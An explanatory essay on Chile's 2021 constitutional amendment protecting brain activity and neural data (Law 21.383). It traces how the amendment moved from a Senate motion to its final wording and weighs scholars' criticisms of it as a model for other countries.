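# Salvador Millaleo on Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment (Law 21.383)

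## The legislative record: how the amendment came out of the Senate

Law 21.383, in force since October 2021, added one paragraph to Article 19 No. 1 of the Constitution of Chile, which guarantees the right to life and to physical and psychic integrity. The new paragraph requires scientific and technological development to serve people, and ordinary legislation to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. According to the congressional library's file on the law, *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile, 2024), Rafael Yuste, the Columbia University neurobiologist whose ideas inspired the reform, told senators that no country had protected brain activity in its constitution before.

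Salvador Millaleo, a Mapuche lawyer and sociologist, teaches at the University of Chile. He earned his law degree there and his doctorate in sociology at Bielefeld in Germany. He researches law and technology as well as indigenous rights, so the amendment falls within his field. Digitally Connected, a research network on young people and digital media, lists him as a legislative adviser in Congress and as a member of a citizens' council that observed Chile's constitution-making. He became a councillor of the National Human Rights Institute for the 2019–2025 term, advised the Constitutional Convention of 2021–22, and advised the interior minister on indigenous affairs until he resigned in 2022. He had no visible role in the amendment, and his name is not on the attendance lists of the Senate commission that prepared it.

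Neurotechnology means devices and methods that record or alter nervous system activity. Some of it is ordinary medicine, such as cochlear implants for deafness. The people behind the amendment worried more about brain–computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands for a machine and might one day send signals back to the brain. They responded with "neurorights", a set of proposed rights to protect the mind and brain data against misuse of such devices.

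### From a workshop at Columbia to a motion in the Senate

The proposal goes back to May 2017, when a group of scientists from several disciplines, the Morningside Group, met for three days at Columbia in a workshop that Yuste co-directed. Later that year Yuste, the philosopher Sara Goering and colleagues published "Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI" in *Nature*. The four priorities were privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation (raising a person's mental capacities by technical means), and bias. The Spanish constitutional lawyer Nuria Reche Tello (2021), in *Nuevos derechos frente a la neurotecnología*, sets out the five rights that Yuste's circle made of them:

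- a right to personal identity, so that no outside technology alters a person's sense of self;
- a right to free will, so that people decide for themselves without manipulation by neurotechnology;
- a right to mental privacy, with strict rules on the sale and use of data from neural activity;
- a right of equal access to mental augmentation;
- a right to protection against bias in algorithms.

The list of neurorights has never been quite stable. The Chilean senators named five rights in their motion, but a few pages later described the content of their "right to neuroprotection" under four headings, as in *Nature*. Yuste gave the commission a version that replaced identity with psychic integrity. In a competing proposal from the same year as the *Nature* article, Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno argued for cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity,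 but did not address algorithmic bias. Chile took up Yuste's version, apparently largely because he came to Chile.

Yuste presented the idea in January 2019 at Congreso Futuro, the Senate's annual gathering of scientists and thinkers, and again in April at the Universidad Católica. On 28 May Senator Guido Girardi announced that he would work with Yuste's NeuroRights Initiative, and by 2 October the collaboration had produced a proposal for constitutional reform. Reche Tello, who gives these dates, does not identify a particular meeting at which the two men agreed on it. Girardi recalled in the Senate that Yuste came to Congreso Futuro three times and raised the alarm on the second visit.

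On 7 October 2020 Girardi and four other senators, Carolina Goic, Francisco Chahuán, Juan Antonio Coloma and Alfonso De Urresti, introduced the motion. Chahuán and Coloma sat on the right, the other three on the centre-left. The motion was accompanied by the neurorights bill, an ordinary statute meant to supply the detail. Girardi explained that the amendment would create the right, and the statute would give neural data the same status as organs, so that anyone wanting to use the data would need the kind of consent a transplant requires. The bill would do this by changing the statutes on patients' rights and on scientific research on human beings, according to *Neuroderecho analisis de la ley no 21383*, a study in the University of Chile's repository. The Senate later approved the bill article by article (Senado de Chile, *Diario de Sesiones del Senado*, 2022), but it has moved much more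 slowly than the amendment did.

The senators had a practical reason for choosing Article 19 No. 1. Article 20 of the Constitution lets people ask a court for quick relief, through the protection action (*acción de protección*), when someone infringes one of a limited list of constitutional rights. Article 19 No. 1 is on that list, as the senators pointed out in their motion, so a person with a complaint about interference with their brain could in principle go to court without waiting for the detailed statute.

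### What the commission heard

The motion went to the Senate's committee on future challenges, science, technology and innovation (the Future Challenges commission), which Girardi chaired. The commission held four sessions between 26 October and 30 November 2020 and considered the two texts together. The attendance list in the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's file includes many rectors, vice-rectors and scientists but few lawyers.

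Yuste told the commission that no neurotechnology then on sale gave cause for concern, but that he was troubled by work in progress at large companies. Facebook had a project to let people type by thinking. By his account, it had finished the first stage, moving a cursor, and was aiming for a vocabulary of a hundred words in the second stage and a thousand in the third. He said that if a company put a brain–computer interface on the Chilean market, only consumer law would govern the sale, and that consumer law gives very little protection. He wanted medical rules to apply, with free and informed consent rather than the weak consent people give when they install an app.

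Girardi went much further, telling the full Senate in April 2021 that neurotechnologies could read a person's unconscious and could plant an invented life story that the brain couldn't distinguish from its own memories. A system still working towards a hundred words is very far from doing either. But the case for acting early doesn't depend on such claims, and Girardi had made a better argument for it in the commission, that a technology becomes hard to limit once an industry has grown up around it.

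Several guests supported the aim but criticized the drafting. María Teresa Muñoz, a vice-rector at the Universidad Católica del Maule, pointed out that the motion's ban on disturbing a person's integrity "without due consent" would seem to permit it with consent. She also asked about people with intellectual disabilities who cannot give consent in the required form. Yuste replied that a statute would set the terms of consent, which left the problem to the second bill.

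The second bill also drew objections. Pedro Maldonado, head of neuroscience at the University of Chile, pointed out that it defined neural data by the activity patterns of neurons, although some techniques measure other things, such as blood flow. A company could therefore collect information about brain activity without being covered by the law. He also objected to a duty to list a device's possible cognitive and emotional effects before anyone consented to it, since nobody knows enough about the nervous system to write a complete list. Eduardo Hebel, rector of the Universidad de la Frontera, recalled that Chile's law on patients' rights had already driven clinical trials abroad. Andrés Varela, of the Universidad Católica de la Santísima Concepción, thought the whole approach too medical. He was more worried about police questioning and employment, where consent may not be free because one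 side holds power over the other.

Abel Wajnerman, a philosopher at the Universidad Alberto Hurtado, asked the commission to decide whether mental privacy should be an absolute right, but it never did. If brain data are like any other personal information, a court order might justify collecting them, much as it justifies a search. If extracting them is more like making a person testify, the right against self-incrimination may rule it out altogether.

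Paulina Ramos, a lawyer at the Universidad Católica's bioethics centre, asked why the reform was in Article 19 No. 1 of the Constitution when No. 4 already protects private life and personal data. Ciro Colombara, the lawyer who argued most fully for the reform, replied that a device that reads someone's thoughts invades their privacy, but one that makes them want, feel or decide something goes further and injures their integrity, because it takes away their capacity to decide for themselves. He argued that No. 1 is broad enough to cover both. He admitted that opinions could differ, and one of his own findings supports treating the issue as one of privacy. He was taking part in a survey of the law in 14 countries, none of which had any rule on brain data, and most favoured covering such data under the existing category of sensitive personal data.

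All five members present voted for the reform in principle, and the commission reported on 4 December.

### How a prohibition became an instruction to legislate

Each chamber of Chile's Congress votes on a bill twice, first "in general", on the idea, and then "in particular", on the text. An amendment to the chapter on rights needs the support of two thirds of the members in office both times, which meant 29 votes in a Senate of 43. The reform received 37 votes on 16 December 2020.

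The only doubts came from Francisco Huenchumilla. He voted in favour, but reminded colleagues that the Constitution already protected psychic integrity, and that courts in countries such as Colombia and the United States adapt old clauses by interpreting them to fit new circumstances. He said the commission had heard a distinguished lawyer who specialised in litigation, and that it ought to hear professors of constitutional law. José Miguel Insulza, who had abstained, said Huenchumilla had expressed doubts he shared, and changed his vote to yes. Huenchumilla's advice was sound, but the commission seems to have followed it only in part. Eduardo Aldunate, a professor of constitutional law in Valparaíso, is on the attendance list for the second round of sessions, but the commission's report contains no remarks by him.

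Three amendments were considered in that round, in March and April 2021. President Sebastián Piñera proposed a general sentence about science serving people that didn't mention the brain. Girardi instead wanted to add "cerebral inviolability" to No. 1, allowing access to neural activity only by law and with consent, and a right to mental privacy to No. 4. Coloma wanted to protect identity and freedom against changes caused by any medical intervention.

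The science minister, Andrés Couve, a neuroscientist himself, argued for a short and general text that would leave the rest of Article 19 undisturbed. His ministry and the senators' advisers then wrote a compromise. It opened much as Piñera's amendment did, left the conditions of use to ordinary legislation, and added a special duty to look after brain activity and the information that comes from it. Ramos suggested putting the word "mental" beside "physical and psychic". Lorena Donoso, who teaches law and technology at the University of Chile, advised against it, because judges might then read the whole paragraph as being about neurorights and nothing else. The word stayed out. Yuste supported the new version, and the three members present approved it unanimously. (The film director Werner Herzog, who was making a documentary about the legislation, attended as well.)

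This was a bigger change than the friendly tone of the sessions suggests. The motion of October 2020 would have forbidden any authority or individual to alter a person's integrity by technological means without consent. The compromise dropped both the prohibition and the word "consent". It largely replaced a rule binding on everyone with an instruction to the legislature, which made the neurorights bill much more important than before.

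Girardi told the Senate on 21 April 2021 that the Morningside Group had drafted the entire reform. That may be true of the original motion, but it cannot be true of the paragraph before the senators that day, because Couve's chief of staff had presented that paragraph to the commission as a merger of the three amendments. The Senate passed it with 39 votes and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

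The file of the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile ends with that letter to the Chamber. Reche Tello adds that the Chamber's science commission received the text on 22 April and reported on 31 May, and that deputies tabled amendments on 3 June. The final vote was on 29 September, with 121 in favour and 5 abstentions, according to Marca Chile's *Chile passes law to protect "neuro-rights" or brain rights* (2021). The votes in favour comfortably exceeded 104, which is two thirds of the Chamber's 155 seats. The headline has probably misled some readers abroad, since the deputies passed the constitutional amendment while the neurorights bill was still in Congress.

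Piñera promulgated the law on 14 October, and the official gazette printed it on 25 October. The paragraph in the *Ley Núm. 21.383* (2021) of the Diario Oficial is slightly firmer than the one the Senate had passed in April, most likely because of the deputies' amendments of June. The law's title also mentions only scientific and technological development at the service of people, whereas the motion's title was about protecting mental integrity against advances in neurotechnology.

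### Amending a constitution that was due for replacement

On 25 October 2020, eighteen days after Girardi and his colleagues tabled their motion, Chileans voted in a national plebiscite to replace the constitution and to have an elected convention write the new one. The senators knew that their paragraph might not last. Ricardo Lagos Weber gave two reasons for going ahead: Congress should keep using its power to amend for as long as it had it, and the reform would be a useful contribution to the convention's debate. Carmen Gloria Aravena likewise hoped that it would get the drafters thinking about the Chile of the future.

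Voters rejected the convention's draft constitution on 4 September 2022. Congress then agreed on a second attempt, with an elected council of 50 and a committee of 24 experts to prepare a first draft, as Monitoreamos reported in *Senado chileno aprueba reforma que habilita nuevo proceso constituyente*. Voters rejected the resulting text too, on 17 December 2023. Either text would have replaced the entire 1980 Constitution, including Article 19. Because both failed, the 2021 paragraph is still in force.

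## The text: what the new paragraph of Article 19 requires

The paragraph now in force has two sentences. The first requires scientific and technological development to serve people and to respect life and physical and psychic integrity. The second provides that a statute must set the requirements, conditions and restrictions for using that development on people, and give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. Zaror Miralles, Bordachar Benoit and Trigo Kramcsák (2021) point out in *Acerca de la necesidad de proteger constitucionalmente la actividad e información cerebral* that very little of this wording comes from the October 2020 motion.

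### The draft and the final wording

| | Motion of October 2020 | Law 21.383 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Physical and psychic integrity lets people enjoy their "individual identity" and their freedom | Scientific and technological development is "at the service of people" |
| Who must comply | Any "authority or individual" | No one by name, apart from the legislator |
| What it forbids | Using technology to increase, diminish or disturb a person's integrity | No listed acts; development must respect life and integrity |
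| Consent | Lifts the ban | No mention |
| Task of the statute | Set the requirements for limiting the right, and for consent | Set requirements, conditions and restrictions for use on people |
| The brain | No mention | Special protection for brain activity and the information from it |

The draft's ban was narrower than its reputation suggests. It applied to technology that changes a person, and a device that only reads the brain doesn't obviously increase, diminish or disturb anything. The senators discussed brain data at length in their explanation of the motion but left it out of the clause. The final wording improves on the draft by including it.

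The draft's treatment of consent worried even lawyers who welcomed the reform. Eleven legal scholars at the Universidad Autónoma de Chile commented on the draft, and Barcia Lehmann, Bedecarratz Scholz and colleagues (2021) noted in *¿Cómo avanzar en los nuevos neuroderechos y en su regulación?* that it allowed Congress to define by statute both when the state could limit the right and what counted as consent. A temporary majority could have provided, for example, that patients who accept free treatment for a catastrophic illness are presumed to consent to interventions on their brains. Zaror Miralles and colleagues point out that a statute that diminished people's integrity could ordinarily be challenged as unconstitutional, but that under the draft a court would have found it harder to strike down because the Constitution itself would have allowed for it.

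The final text avoids most of that danger because the statute it calls for would restrict the use of technology, whereas the draft's statute would have restricted the right. But López-Silva and Madrid (2022), in *Acerca de la protección constitucional de los neuroderechos*, still read it as delegating the power to limit the right, and suggest that Congress should need a larger majority than usual to pass such a law.

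They also describe the last round of drafting, in a joint committee of senators and deputies that proposed the final wording on 6 September 2021. Deputy Tohá wanted to put consent back in the text because nobody knows where this kind of research will end. Advisers to Senator Coloma preferred to leave consent to statutes, which can make exceptions for emergencies. Lorena Donoso, who had advised against the word "mental" earlier in the year, argued that a consent rule did not belong among rights that people cannot sign away, and that consent alone would not be enough in some cases. Her argument was the strongest, and the committee left consent out of the text.

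Two smaller changes matter for interpretation. Congress added "restrictions" to the list of things the statute must set, so that a law could narrow what people may do with the technology. The deputies also chose "especially" to replace a word that presented brain activity as "included" in the protection, because they feared that judges would read the earlier word as excluding anything unlisted.

### Clause by clause

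Pino Pino (2024), in *Neuroderechos y dogmática constitucional*, divides the paragraph into four provisions. One gives Congress a subject to legislate on. The other three limit what Congress may do with it, and in his view they repeat limits that Chilean law already contained. He concludes that the amendment creates no substantive new right. His division helps in reading the text, but his conclusion is a little too strong for one of the provisions.

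**Development at the service of people.** Article 1 of the Constitution already places the State at the service of the human person, and Pino Pino reads the new words as a narrower version of the same idea. It is less clear whom they bind. Zaror Miralles and colleagues object that the paragraph refers only to "development", which is not a person or body that anyone could sue. Article 6 makes the Constitution binding on every person, institution and group, so it covers companies and laboratories. Still, it is hard to think of a product that this clause would forbid by itself. Without a further statute, it can serve only as a vague standard for judging other rules and acts. It does extend to technology, whoever makes it, a principle that Article 1 applies to the State.

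**Respect for life and for physical and psychic integrity.** This clause needs no statute and adds almost nothing, because the older right in the first line of No. 1 already applies directly and people can defend it through the protection action. Zaror Miralles and colleagues observe that neural activity can be regarded as a physical or a psychological process, and the old wording covers it either way. An implant that damaged someone's ability to think would have violated psychic integrity even before the 2021 amendment.

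**A statute on requirements, conditions and restrictions.** This clause calls for a statute, and it cannot operate until Congress passes one. It applies to the use on people of scientific and technological development in general, not only to technology that acts on the brain. Pino Pino gives the examples of a law keeping minors off certain online platforms and a ban on electronic devices below a certain age. Congress could have passed either law before 2021, but it now has a duty to regulate, though the paragraph sets no deadline and no penalty for doing nothing. Any statute it passes must also comply with Article 19 No. 26, which forbids statutes that affect a constitutional right in its essence.

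**Special protection for brain activity and its information.** In the Spanish text, this duty also falls on "the law", so it binds the legislator first. Zaror Miralles and colleagues note that the expression "brain activity" had no counterpart in Chilean legal culture. Pino Pino answers in effect that Chilean law already covered the substance, and he lists four statutes, on patients' rights, private data, research with human beings, and organ transplants. The last is a weak example, because it deals with brain activity only to determine when someone is dead. Pino Pino writes that the new clause raises protections from ordinary statutes to constitutional rank.

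The new paragraph does add a modest protection. Congress can usually repeal a statute by ordinary majority, but if it stripped brain data of protection today, it would violate the Constitution. Some of that protection already existed, because No. 4 of the same article has expressly protected personal data since 2018 and surely covers data from an identifiable person's brain. The new element is the word "especially", which requires Congress to give brain data more than the ordinary minimum but lets it decide how much more.

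### A right, a duty or a guide for judges

Article 19 lists what the Constitution "assures to all persons", and the new paragraph is part of that list, which is the best textual argument for reading it as a new individual right. The motion's sponsors intended to create one. According to the file of the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile, they put their "right to neuroprotection" in No. 1 because the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, in a 2013 judgment against Peru, had treated a person's integrity as an expression of human dignity.

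A right needs some content that its holder can demand from somebody, but López-Silva and Madrid observe that the final text, unlike other parts of Article 19, doesn't identify the particular rights it protects. The motion had four headings, and Barcia Lehmann and colleagues thought that all four went beyond personal integrity, the subject of No. 1. They linked privacy and algorithmic bias with No. 4, self-determination with personal liberty in No. 7, and fair access to enhancement with equality in No. 2. They proposed a much simpler text, a right to "physical, psychic and neurological integrity", but Congress didn't adopt it. That wording would have plainly conferred a right and put the brain on the same footing as the body and the psyche.

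In *Derecho del trabajo*, a study of the amendment's effect on labour law, Padilla Parga (2024) reads the amendment as a duty on the legislator and finds no individual right that a worker or a union could enforce. This reading fits the second sentence of the paragraph well but gives the first little effect. It could also make the protection action harder to use. Barcia Lehmann and colleagues had warned, when commenting on the draft, that courts might refuse that remedy for a clause that refers the matter to a statute. Chilean judges have already disagreed about whether the action covers both paragraphs of No. 21, on economic freedom, although the Constitution does not distinguish between them.

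The paragraph can also be read mainly as guidance for judges on how to understand older rights. López-Silva and Madrid treat constitutional guarantees as principles that contain unwritten rules, and see the amendment as spelling out part of what integrity already meant. The deputies chose the word "especially", which supports this reading because it makes protecting the brain one form of protecting integrity. On this view, a judge who hears a complaint about psychic integrity should treat that right as covering brain activity and brain data, even if Congress has passed no further legislation.

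The most plausible reading combines the duty on Congress with this guidance for judges. It gives both sentences some effect without reading an enforceable prohibition into a text from which Congress removed one. A claimant would rely on the old right to psychic integrity and cite the new paragraph in support. The point is not settled. In Pino Pino's account, the Supreme Court mentioned the paragraph as a mandate of protection in its 2023 Emotiv ruling but did not interpret it further. He adds that no source of Chilean law contains the word "neurorights". Descriptions of the amendment as having put neurorights in the Constitution therefore don't reflect its wording.

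### What counts as the mind

Lawyers and philosophers have also objected that Chile is legislating about the mind without defining it. López-Silva and Madrid (2022) make the fullest version of this objection in *Protegiendo la mente*, though they direct it at the neurorights bill, not the amendment. The bill's stated aim, in its first article, is to protect psychic integrity, but it defines only neuronal data, as information obtained from the activity of people's neurons, and never returns to the psychic. They argue that the bill either fails to protect psychic integrity or treats the mind and the activity of neurons as the same thing, which many philosophers deny.

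López-Silva and Madrid's simplest example is pain. When one person hurts another, the law punishes them for causing the conscious experience of pain, and the firing of certain neurons matters only because it produces that experience. They also imagine that a man called Martín joins NeuroMatch, an app that pairs people with similar brain data. A hacker breaks into the data bank and steers Martín's behaviour by sending electrical impulses through his phone. The hacker's lawyers argue that a mind is just observable conduct, that Martín noticed nothing odd, and that his mind therefore suffered no harm. López-Silva and Madrid accept that the hacker is guilty of unauthorised access in any case. They worry that a court without a concept of the mental couldn't say how serious the injury was, or separate psychological damage from the intrusion. Article 21 of Chile's Civil Code adds to the problem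 because it gives technical words the meaning specialists give them, and the specialists disagree.

The best answer draws on López-Silva and Madrid's own concessions. They write that laws don't need to be philosophical treatises on the nature of their objects. In their article on the amendment, they praise Congress for leaving out contested terms such as "mental integrity", since nobody has settled whether consciousness is wholly a product of the brain. The pain example also supports this answer, because courts have long punished people for causing pain without a theory of what pain is. The constitutional paragraph also avoids the bill's mistake, because it mentions psychic integrity and brain activity separately and never equates them.

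This defends a constitution well but works less well for a statute, which has to specify what companies may collect and what judges should punish. Even for a statute, the urgent question may be less philosophical than López-Silva and Madrid suppose. Pedro Maldonado complained to the Future Challenges commission that a definition based on neurons leaves out devices that measure blood flow. A company could use that gap without taking any view on consciousness.

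### A headset that measures fatigue

Suppose a bus company in Santiago orders its drivers to wear a headset that estimates tiredness from the brain's electrical signals and sends a score to a supervisor. Portable devices that record such signals are already on sale, according to *Neuroderechos en Chile* (2026), and Padilla Parga cites a report about wristbands for monitoring bus drivers' emotions in Beijing. If a driver objects to the headset, what does the new paragraph do for her?

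The requirement that technology serve people doesn't decide the case, because the company can reply that the headset serves both passengers and the driver by preventing crashes. Her position is stronger if the company also uses the scores to set bonuses or choose whom to dismiss, since she can then argue that it is treating her as a mere means. But the clause contains no test for distinguishing a safety device from a tool of discipline.

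Respect for life and integrity helps both sides. A tired driver endangers lives, including her own. The headset reads her brain without altering it, so she would have to show that constant monitoring harms her psychologically, or argue the case on privacy instead. When addressing the senators, Ciro Colombara similarly distinguished devices that read thoughts from devices that change them.

The order to legislate doesn't help her against the company, because it is addressed to Congress, and the neurorights bill was still pending in 2026. Existing labour law helps her much more. Article 184 of the Labour Code obliges employers to take all necessary measures to protect workers' life and health effectively. Padilla Parga prefers this duty to the constitutional paragraph because it binds the employer directly, forms part of the employment contract, and is breached when the employer fails to prevent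 an avoidable risk. Article 154 bis requires the employer to keep workers' personal data confidential, and a worker can bring a claim for violation of fundamental rights under Article 485 and the articles that follow. He could have added that the company will also invoke Article 184, arguing that measuring fatigue is one of the necessary measures.

The special protection of brain information fits her case best, since the signals and the score both come from her brain. Padilla Parga thinks that even this protection adds nothing at work, because Chilean labour law already has a principle of protecting the worker, which judges should apply to brain data too. He is probably right about most cases, but the clause could still matter where the company has another way to deal with tiredness, such as a reaction test before each shift or stricter limits on driving hours. A judge weighing the employer's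 powers against the driver's privacy could then cite the Constitution as a reason to require a method that doesn't use brain data.

Under the 2020 draft, she might have been worse off. The company could have argued that a headset that only measures doesn't disturb anyone's integrity. If that failed, it could have pointed to a consent form she had signed to keep her job.

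## The commentary: is the amendment a sound model?

Searches in Spanish, English and German have found no text by Salvador Millaleo on the amendment, so there is no basis for attributing a view on it to him. Many other lawyers and philosophers have assessed it, and opinion has become less enthusiastic since 2020.

While Congress was still debating the amendment, the European University Institute in Florence published *Chile at the Forefront of Neurorights Protection*, an opinion piece that welcomed the initiative and reported a call by Miguel Ángel Moratinos, a former Spanish foreign minister, to treat it as a model. The piece was about the motion of October 2020, which contained a ban that Congress later dropped, so it praised a different text from the one that became Law 21.383. A few years later, Arriagada-Bruneau, Wajnerman and López-Silva wrote in *AI and Neurotechnology Regulation in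 Chile* that the amendment and the neurorights bill had both faced criticism despite initial support.

### Old threats under a new name

The bluntest criticism comes from the legal scholars Zúñiga Fajuri and Villavicencio Miranda in *La trivialidad de los neuroderechos* ("The triviality of neurorights"). They argue that neurorights restate threats already recognized in law, that the term has no standard definition, and that its promoters chose the wrong legal tools.

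Two hypothetical cases illustrate the charge of redundancy. A company that sold recordings of an identifiable customer's brain signals without permission would violate the protection of personal data in Article 19 No. 4. An employer who forced an implant on a worker would violate the right to physical and psychic integrity in No. 1. Either victim could have brought a protection action before 2021, because Article 20 already listed both clauses. This existing route to court weakens the practical reason the senators gave for choosing No. 1.

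Overlap isn't always a fault, though. When Congress added personal data to No. 4 in 2018, lawyers could already derive much of that protection from the older words about private life. The explicit wording spared claimants an argument they might have lost. A defender of Law 21.383 can say that Congress did the same for the brain. But Chile had had an ordinary statute on personal data since 1999, with definitions and duties that judges could apply alongside the new words, and the brain clause had no such statute when it was adopted.

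The complaint about definitions is also fair. Ienca (2021), in *On Neurorights*, defined neurorights as ethical, legal or natural principles of freedom or entitlement that concern a person's cerebral and mental domain. Chile's paragraph plainly contains a neuroright under a definition this wide. Compared with Yuste's list of five, it contains something close to mental privacy and a general respect for integrity, but nothing on augmentation or algorithmic bias. A foreign legislator who hears that Chile "adopted neurorights" therefore learns very little about what to copy.

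A constitutional right mostly helps after the event, and only one claimant at a time. Someone who buys a headset is unlikely to know where the recordings go, and even less likely to hire a lawyer to find out. An authority that could inspect products before sale, demand records and impose fines would suit this problem better. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* (2026) pointed out that Chile still had no clear regulator for the field. So even if the amendment adds something to the law, few users will ever benefit from it directly.

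### Whether more rights can mean less protection

A second objection is rights inflation, the worry that each new fundamental right lowers the value of the rest. In the subtitle of *Los neuroderechos como instrumento de protección del individuo*, de Montalvo Jääskeläinen (2025) expresses this worry by saying that more can be worse.

Fundamental rights are useful because they normally override ordinary considerations such as cost and convenience. If every new technology brings its own set of rights, those rights will conflict, and judges will have to balance them as if they were ordinary interests. For example, a right of equal access to mental augmentation would require the state to pay for enhancement or ration it. The money could well come from the health care that other rights require.

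Law 21.383 mostly avoids this version of the objection because Congress left augmentation out. The redundancy and inflation objections also conflict here. If the paragraph creates no new right, as Pino Pino concluded, it can hardly have inflated the catalogue of rights. Chile kept the parts of Yuste's list that existing law already covered best and dropped those that would have burdened the catalogue.

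The other way is more worrying for Chile. When a constitution protects one thing by name, lawyers can argue that its drafters left similar things out on purpose. The Chilean paragraph names the brain. Padilla Parga mentioned wristbands for monitoring bus drivers' emotions. If such a wristband estimates stress from pulse and skin, the employer can say that the special protection doesn't apply because the device never measures the brain. But the driver minds her boss knowing how she feels, whichever part of her body the device measures.

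Stanford Law School called inferred mental data a grey zone even under Chile's rules. The paragraph probably covers a score that software computes from brain signals, since it is information from brain activity, but probably not one computed from a voice, a face or a typing rhythm. The ordinary protections for personal data and psychic integrity still apply to that second kind of score, so the amendment leaves no one worse off unless a judge treats the omission as deliberate. But a country that copied the wording would also lack specific protection for these scores.

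Villavicencio and Zúñiga returned to the subject with Giacomo Belisario in *Neuroderechos en Chile*, arguing that neurorights have served more as a political tool than as legal protection. Unlike the critics' other claims, this one depends on the amendment's practical effects. The critics have found several overlaps, gaps and contradictions by comparing legal texts, but that method can't establish whether the amendment led a manufacturer to rewrite its terms of use or made users more careful with their data. Companies may act on a redundant clause and ignore a well-drafted one, so someone would have to study how they responded.

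### The case for hurrying

Zaror Miralles and colleagues also attack the reform's premises, which they trace to the short 2017 *Nature* article. That does seem a thin basis for amending a constitution, but a short article can still be right about the dangers.

A better reason for doubt is Yuste's admission to the senators that nothing yet on sale worried him. In *Neurorights in the Constitution*, Ruiz, Valera and colleagues consider the reasons for urgency weak. One of the group, Paulina Ramos, had spoken before the commission. They also find the concepts in the proposed laws ambiguous and warn that overprotective laws can damage medical research, as they say recent Chilean legislation already has. This warning applies mainly to the neurorights bill, because the amendment by itself puts no new conditions on clinical trials. But the amendment could still shape whatever statute Congress eventually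 writes.

In *Neurotecnologías y neuroderechos*, Amunátegui Perelló (2025) takes the other side and describes the technical systems that he thinks make neurorights necessary. Girardi's argument for setting limits before an industry develops also still has force. If both men are right about the danger, Chile needed rules early, but that doesn't mean the first one should have been a constitutional paragraph without definitions, a regulator or penalties.

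The timing also weakens the argument that the reform was an urgent response. Congress passed the amendment in about a year, despite the two-thirds requirement, while the neurorights bill was still pending in April 2026, five and a half years after its introduction. The amendment needed the harder vote but probably passed first because it required so little of anyone. Senators and deputies could agree that brain activity deserves special protection without agreeing on who may collect brain data, with what kind of consent, or who would check. Critics of the draft had raised these questions, which went into the bill.

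### Constitution or statute

López-Silva and Madrid (2021) asked in *Sobre la conveniencia de incluir los neuroderechos en la Constitución* whether neurorights belonged in the Constitution or in ordinary law. The article appeared on 30 June 2021, after the deputies had received the Senate's text.

The main argument for putting the protection in the Constitution is durability. A later majority can repeal a statute, perhaps after lobbying by the firms the statute regulates, but it can't so easily repeal a paragraph of Article 19. A constitutional clause also applies to every branch of law, so judges can use the same principle in a labour dispute or a data dispute. Someone who thinks the danger lies decades ahead should give these points a good deal of weight.

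Ordinary law has the advantage in almost everything else. A statute can define brain data, name an authority, set fines and make exceptions for emergencies. Congress can also correct its mistakes, which are likely in this field. Pedro Maldonado objected to the bill's definition of neural data within weeks of the bill's introduction. If that definition had been in the Constitution, correcting it would have required two thirds of both chambers. The vagueness of Law 21.383 is an advantage here, because such a general text is unlikely to go out of date.

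In principle a country can have both, and Chile's senators planned to. But they passed the amendment first, and it tells Congress to legislate without setting a deadline, so it depends on that same Congress to carry it out. López-Silva and Madrid later suggested requiring a larger majority for such a statute, which would protect people against a careless law but make it even harder to pass any law. With the bill stuck for this long, the risk of having no law looks greater than the risk of a careless one. A country that wanted to imitate Chile could pass the statute first, or set a deadline for the legislature in the amendment.

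Arriagada-Bruneau and colleagues compare the amendment with Chile's handling of artificial intelligence, where legislators have worked through ordinary bills, numbers 15869-19 and 16821-19. A statute on AI would carry out some of the amendment's order to legislate, which isn't limited to the brain. Since decoding brain signals usually relies on machine learning, a well-drafted AI law could govern headsets before the neurorights bill does.

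### Whether data protection would be enough

If the special clause is redundant, the obvious alternative is simply to treat brain data as personal data. Cornejo-Plaza and Cippitani (2024), in *Los Neurodatos y su protección frente a la Inteligencia Artificial*, examine whether neurodata are just personal data or need a specific rule like Chile's. Isabel Cornejo-Plaza, a researcher at the Universidad Autónoma de Chile, has reviewed the criticisms of neurorights at length and still defends these rights. She thinks data protection alone isn't enough.

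Her reason is that neurodata need interpretation, and interpreting them may reveal thoughts and intentions. She argues that data protection law doesn't separate kinds of data by the information they contain. This creates a problem for consent. Someone who lets a company record their brain signals for a meditation app agrees to what the company can learn from the recording today. If better software can extract far more from the same recording in ten years, the original consent didn't really cover that. Data law also does little about a device that changes what someone feels or wants, though Chile's older right to psychic integrity already covered that.

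The critics can answer the first part, because data laws do make some distinctions by content. They commonly protect sensitive data, such as health records, more strictly, and most countries in Colombara's survey favoured treating brain data as sensitive. The stricter rules could include a duty to ask for consent again before using an old recording for a new purpose.

If, as Cornejo-Plaza argues, the content of the information is what counts, then it shouldn't matter much whether it came from the brain. A few years of someone's search history may reveal more about their intentions than a cheap headset does. Her argument is a good reason to protect information about the mind whatever its source, but Law 21.383 protects information by its source. Defenders can reply that people choose what they type and can't choose whether to have brain activity. That is true and may justify some extra care,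 but the same reasoning applies to other involuntary signals, such as a person's pulse.

### One list for every country

Yuste's project was universal from the start. In *Rafael Yuste, neurobiólogo profesor en la Universidad de Columbia, sobre neuroderechos*, an interview for the University of Chile's human rights yearbook, Iriarte Rivas and Olivares Muñoz (2021) discussed with him the recognition of neurorights as human rights, which would make them the same everywhere. *A Situated Approach to Neurorights Legislation in Chile* rejects that starting point and argues that whether the law can protect the mind without new rights should be considered separately for each legal system. It concludes that existing Chilean law gives enough protection against harm from neurotechnology in most relevant cases.

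The study also finds that Chile's proposals moved from the universal position towards a situated one during the legislative debate, although they remain too weakly grounded in Chilean law. The amendment's history fits this well. The motion began with a list devised in New York, and the final paragraph attached its one special duty to psychic integrity, an old Chilean right.

This seems to me the most useful of the critical positions, because it makes the amendment's value as a model depend on the protections a country already has. A sentence that may be superfluous in Chile could be valuable in a country whose constitution says nothing about psychic integrity or personal data, or whose citizens have no quick way to reach a court. A foreign lawyer can also learn little from a Chilean ruling under Article 19 until she has checked how much of it rested on the new paragraph and how much on rights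 her own country may lack.

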